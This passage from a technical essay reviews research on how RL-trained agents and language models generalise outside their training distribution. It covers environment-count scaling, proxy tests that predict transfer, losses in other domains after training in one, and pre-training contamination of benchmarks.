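Adding problems was less reliable, and its effect depended on the model. When Sancaktar and colleagues added 20,000 generated problems from one environment to 25,000 real ones and kept the amount of training fixed, Qwen3-8B's mathematics scores stayed the same or fell slightly, while those of two other models improved.

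*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in small networks with no knowledge of language, trained offline on recordings of Procgen play. Recordings from more levels improved returns on new levels for every method tested, while more recordings from the same levels did not. These were within-distribution tests, but they show that the benefit of variety does not depend on pretraining on text.

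Adding environments may also help less as their number grows. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, built a system that looks up real online services and writes working imitations of them, such as a travel booking service with its own database. They trained models of three sizes on 50, 75 and 85 of these environments, first by supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and then by reinforcement learning. Scores on a separate tool-use test rose with each increase, but less from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75.

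Xu and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. If every doubling added the same number of points, the first step would add

log(75/50) ÷ log(85/75) ≈ 3.2

times as many points as the second. A smaller second gain is therefore what steady logarithmic growth would produce, and three closely spaced points cannot show whether growth is slowing faster than that.

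Environment counts from different generators are not comparable either. The 4-billion-parameter EnvFactory model scored 48.5 on the tool-use test after training on 85 environments, while a model from a rival project scored 40.8 after training on 526. Much of this difference came from the supervised stage, because the EnvFactory model scored only 41.4 with reinforcement learning alone. That score was still at least as good as the rival's, with about a sixth as many environments. A scaling law in the number of environments holds for one generator and one training method, so another developer would have to fit it again.

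### When training scores predict transfer

If agents that did well in training also did well elsewhere, developers could select agents without OOD tests. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues tested whether they do in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (2022), using a simulated robot finger that had to touch a cube or push it to a target.

They built each agent in two stages:

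1. An encoder, a network that compresses a camera image into ten numbers, trained on simulated images with cubes of eight colours. The researchers trained 240 encoders.
2. A policy trained to control the finger from the encoder's output and the positions of the joints, while the encoder stayed fixed. It saw cubes in only four of the eight colours. There were 11,520 policies in total.

The tests used colours that had appeared in the encoder's training data but not the policy's, then colours that had appeared in neither. For the touching task, the researchers also replaced the cube with a sphere, and they tried some of the policies on a real robot.

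The policy's reward in training correlated with its reward on colours the encoder had been trained on, but not with its reward on colours new to the encoder. A plausible reason is that the encoder still gives the cube's position correctly for colours it was trained on, so the policy receives much the same input as in its own training. The encoder then acts as a state abstraction, treating a red cube and a green cube in the same place alike. If the colour is new to the encoder, even a policy that was excellent in training may receive the wrong position.

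A test that needs much less compute did predict transfer. Träuble and colleagues trained a small network to work out the cube's position and other properties from the encoder's ten numbers, then measured its errors on images with the new colours. When the errors were small, agents using that encoder tended to cope well with the same kind of change. Errors about the cube's position and rotation accounted for most of the correlation. Learning to touch the cube took about 1,000 times as much compute as this test, and learning to push it took about 10,000 times as much, so a developer could reject poor encoders before training any agents.

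The proxy also predicted performance on the real robot. Across 960 policies tested with a red cube, those whose encoders had small errors on real images tended to do better. The researchers then picked 50 policies with good proxy scores and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% brought the finger to within 5 cm of the cube, without any training on the real robot.

However, calculating the proxy score requires labelled images from the new conditions. Developers can collect these images for changes they anticipate, such as moving a robot from a simulator to the real world, but not for changes they don't expect.

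In some encoders, each of the ten numbers tracks a separate property, such as colour or position. Policies trained with these encoders did no better on new colours than policies whose encoders were equally accurate but mixed the properties together, although the researchers had expected the separation to help.

Rankings of training methods can change too. Mediratta and colleagues trained agents on recordings of mixed quality from a single Procgen level and tested them on that level. Specialised offline algorithms matched or beat behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. When the team trained agents on recordings from 200 levels and tested them on new levels, behavioural cloning outperformed the specialised algorithms. Choosing an algorithm by its score on the single familiar level would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one for new levels.

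### Gains in one domain and losses in others

Training a language model in one domain can lower its scores in others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters in one of four text-based domains and tested it in all four. The domains were ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (finding a product in an online shop), Sokoban (pushing a box to a target) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments). The table gives success rates. The starting model had already had some supervised training, because it almost never succeeded in SciWorld without it.

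| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Every model improved greatly in its own domain but got worse in all three others, so within-distribution scores alone would have shown steady progress. Another table in the paper lists the ALFWorld-trained model's success rate in WebShop as 17.8%, which would be an even larger loss.

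Similarity between domains did not prevent a drop in performance. SciWorld resembles ALFWorld more than it resembles a shop or a box puzzle, since both involve carrying and using objects in rooms. Yet training in ALFWorld caused the largest drop in SciWorld success, from 18.0% to 10.0%.

An agent's losses in other domains depend on the training domain as well as on how much the agent learns there. The model trained in ALFWorld had the largest gain and, by Liu and colleagues' ranking, the worst results elsewhere, which suggests that larger gains come with larger losses. But when they trained the Sokoban model for twice as long, its gain rose to 68 points and it still ranked ahead of the ALFWorld and WebShop models in other domains.

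Liu and colleagues propose that losses are smaller when a domain has long observations, which force the agent to pick out what matters, and tasks that take many steps. SciWorld and Sokoban both have long tasks and fairly long observations, and training on them caused the smallest losses. ALFWorld has the shortest observations. With only four domains, many other properties could explain the order equally well, and the researchers call this evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

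To test the first property, they added irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to the observations in half of the training episodes, leaving the goals and rewards unchanged. In each of six comparisons, the total score outside the training domain rose by between 6% and 33%, as calculated from the published success rates. The paper gives higher percentages for three of the six. However, the extra text mostly reduced the damage rather than producing positive transfer. Of the nine scores outside the training domain for models trained from the starting model in the table, eight were still below the starting model's own.

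An average gain can hide a loss in one domain. At all three sizes, the EnvFactory models improved on average on a set of simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. But their telecom scores fell from 22.8 to 16.7 for the smallest model, from 13.2 to 12.3 for the middle one and from 21.9 to 13.2 for the largest. The training environments covered commerce and travel but had no telecom category. The drop came from the supervised stage, and reinforcement learning then recovered part of it.

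### What a language model has already seen

In the robot experiment, the researchers knew which colours the encoder had seen, so they could separate changes that were new only to the policy from changes that were new to the whole agent. Developers can rarely do this for a language model, because an environment missing from its reinforcement learning may still appear in its pre-training text, the large collection of documents from which it first learned language.

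Training before reinforcement learning can strongly affect how an agent performs in environments that the reinforcement learning didn't include. Liu and colleagues compared two starting models, only one of which had trained on recordings from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. Neither had trained on recordings from Sokoban. After reinforcement learning in WebShop, success in ALFWorld fell by 22% of its initial value in the model trained on recordings and by 58% in the other. In Sokoban, success fell by 36% in the model trained on recordings and rose by 2% in the other.

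The tests in the other studies have the same weakness. Sorting and Sudoku, two of RLVE's problem types, are standard textbook material, and Zeng and colleagues adapted many environments from programming contests, whose solutions are often public. The model has to work out the answers without running a program, but it may have read how to solve such problems. The mathematics tests in the code-generation study include a 2024 competition whose problems were public before Qwen3 was released in 2025.

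He and colleagues trained on 11 software repositories and tested on 12 different ones from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but the test repositories are public projects that a language model could have read during pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training.

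The comparisons still have some value despite prior exposure. Zeng and colleagues started from the same pre-trained model whether they used one environment or 256, so pre-training alone cannot explain why using 256 worked better. The same is true of the comparison between one repository and eight. But these comparisons don't show whether the extra variety taught the model general ways of handling new rules or made it better at using knowledge it already had. In the second case, the gains could disappear in an environment that resembles nothing in the pre-training text.

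Results on SciWorld offer some support for the second explanation. The model in Liu and colleagues' study almost never succeeded there at first, and even extensive reinforcement learning left its success rate near zero. Reinforcement learning began to help only after supervised training that included expert demonstrations. An agent that almost never receives a reward has little to learn from, so reinforcement learning had to build on skills from an earlier training stage.

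A cleaner test would use rules invented after the model's pre-training that the agent could discover only by acting. Changing a familiar game could also separate the two explanations. If Sokoban required pulling boxes instead of pushing them, a model that relied on what it had read about the game would keep making the wrong moves, while one that had learned to work out rules would adjust after a few attempts.

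### Whether OOD scaling should wait

The 2021 footnote's advice to wait was probably due to the lack of a consistent measure of success outside the training distribution. The recent studies avoid this problem by using a fixed test. An agent trained on one repository and an agent trained on eight are tested on the same 12 new repositories, so comparing their scores shows whether more training variety helps, without measuring how far the new repositories are from the old ones. A measure of distance is still necessary to compare different shifts, such as new repositories and new apps.

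The concern in the footnote about unattainable targets also applies more narrowly than it seemed. If training had left the right behaviour in the new repositories completely undetermined, adding repositories would not have raised the success rate from 18% to 26%. The agents still fail at most of the tasks, which is far from the 2021 proposal's standard of success on almost all of them, but researchers can measure progress towards that standard before any agent reaches it.

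Postponing the OOD tests can also hide losses, a problem the footnote omits. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the within-distribution curve rises while the curves for the three other domains fall. Researchers who postponed the OOD tests would record only the gain, and their results would encourage the training that caused the losses.

Research on OOD scaling has so far been weak on forecasting. Within the training distribution, researchers have fitted scaling laws to small runs and checked them against runs with ten or a hundred times the compute. An equivalent test outside the distribution would be to fit a curve to agents trained on one, two, four and eight repositories, predict the success rate of an agent trained on 64, and then train that agent to check the prediction. The data on different worlds from He and colleagues stop at 11 repositories, and their one forecast for a larger run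 was for mathematical problems.

Such a check is more urgent because the gains in their data are shrinking. Going from four repositories to eight added less than one point, and it matters a great deal to developers whether this reflects the loss of variants or a limit to what more repositories can do. More precise within-distribution laws would not distinguish between these explanations.
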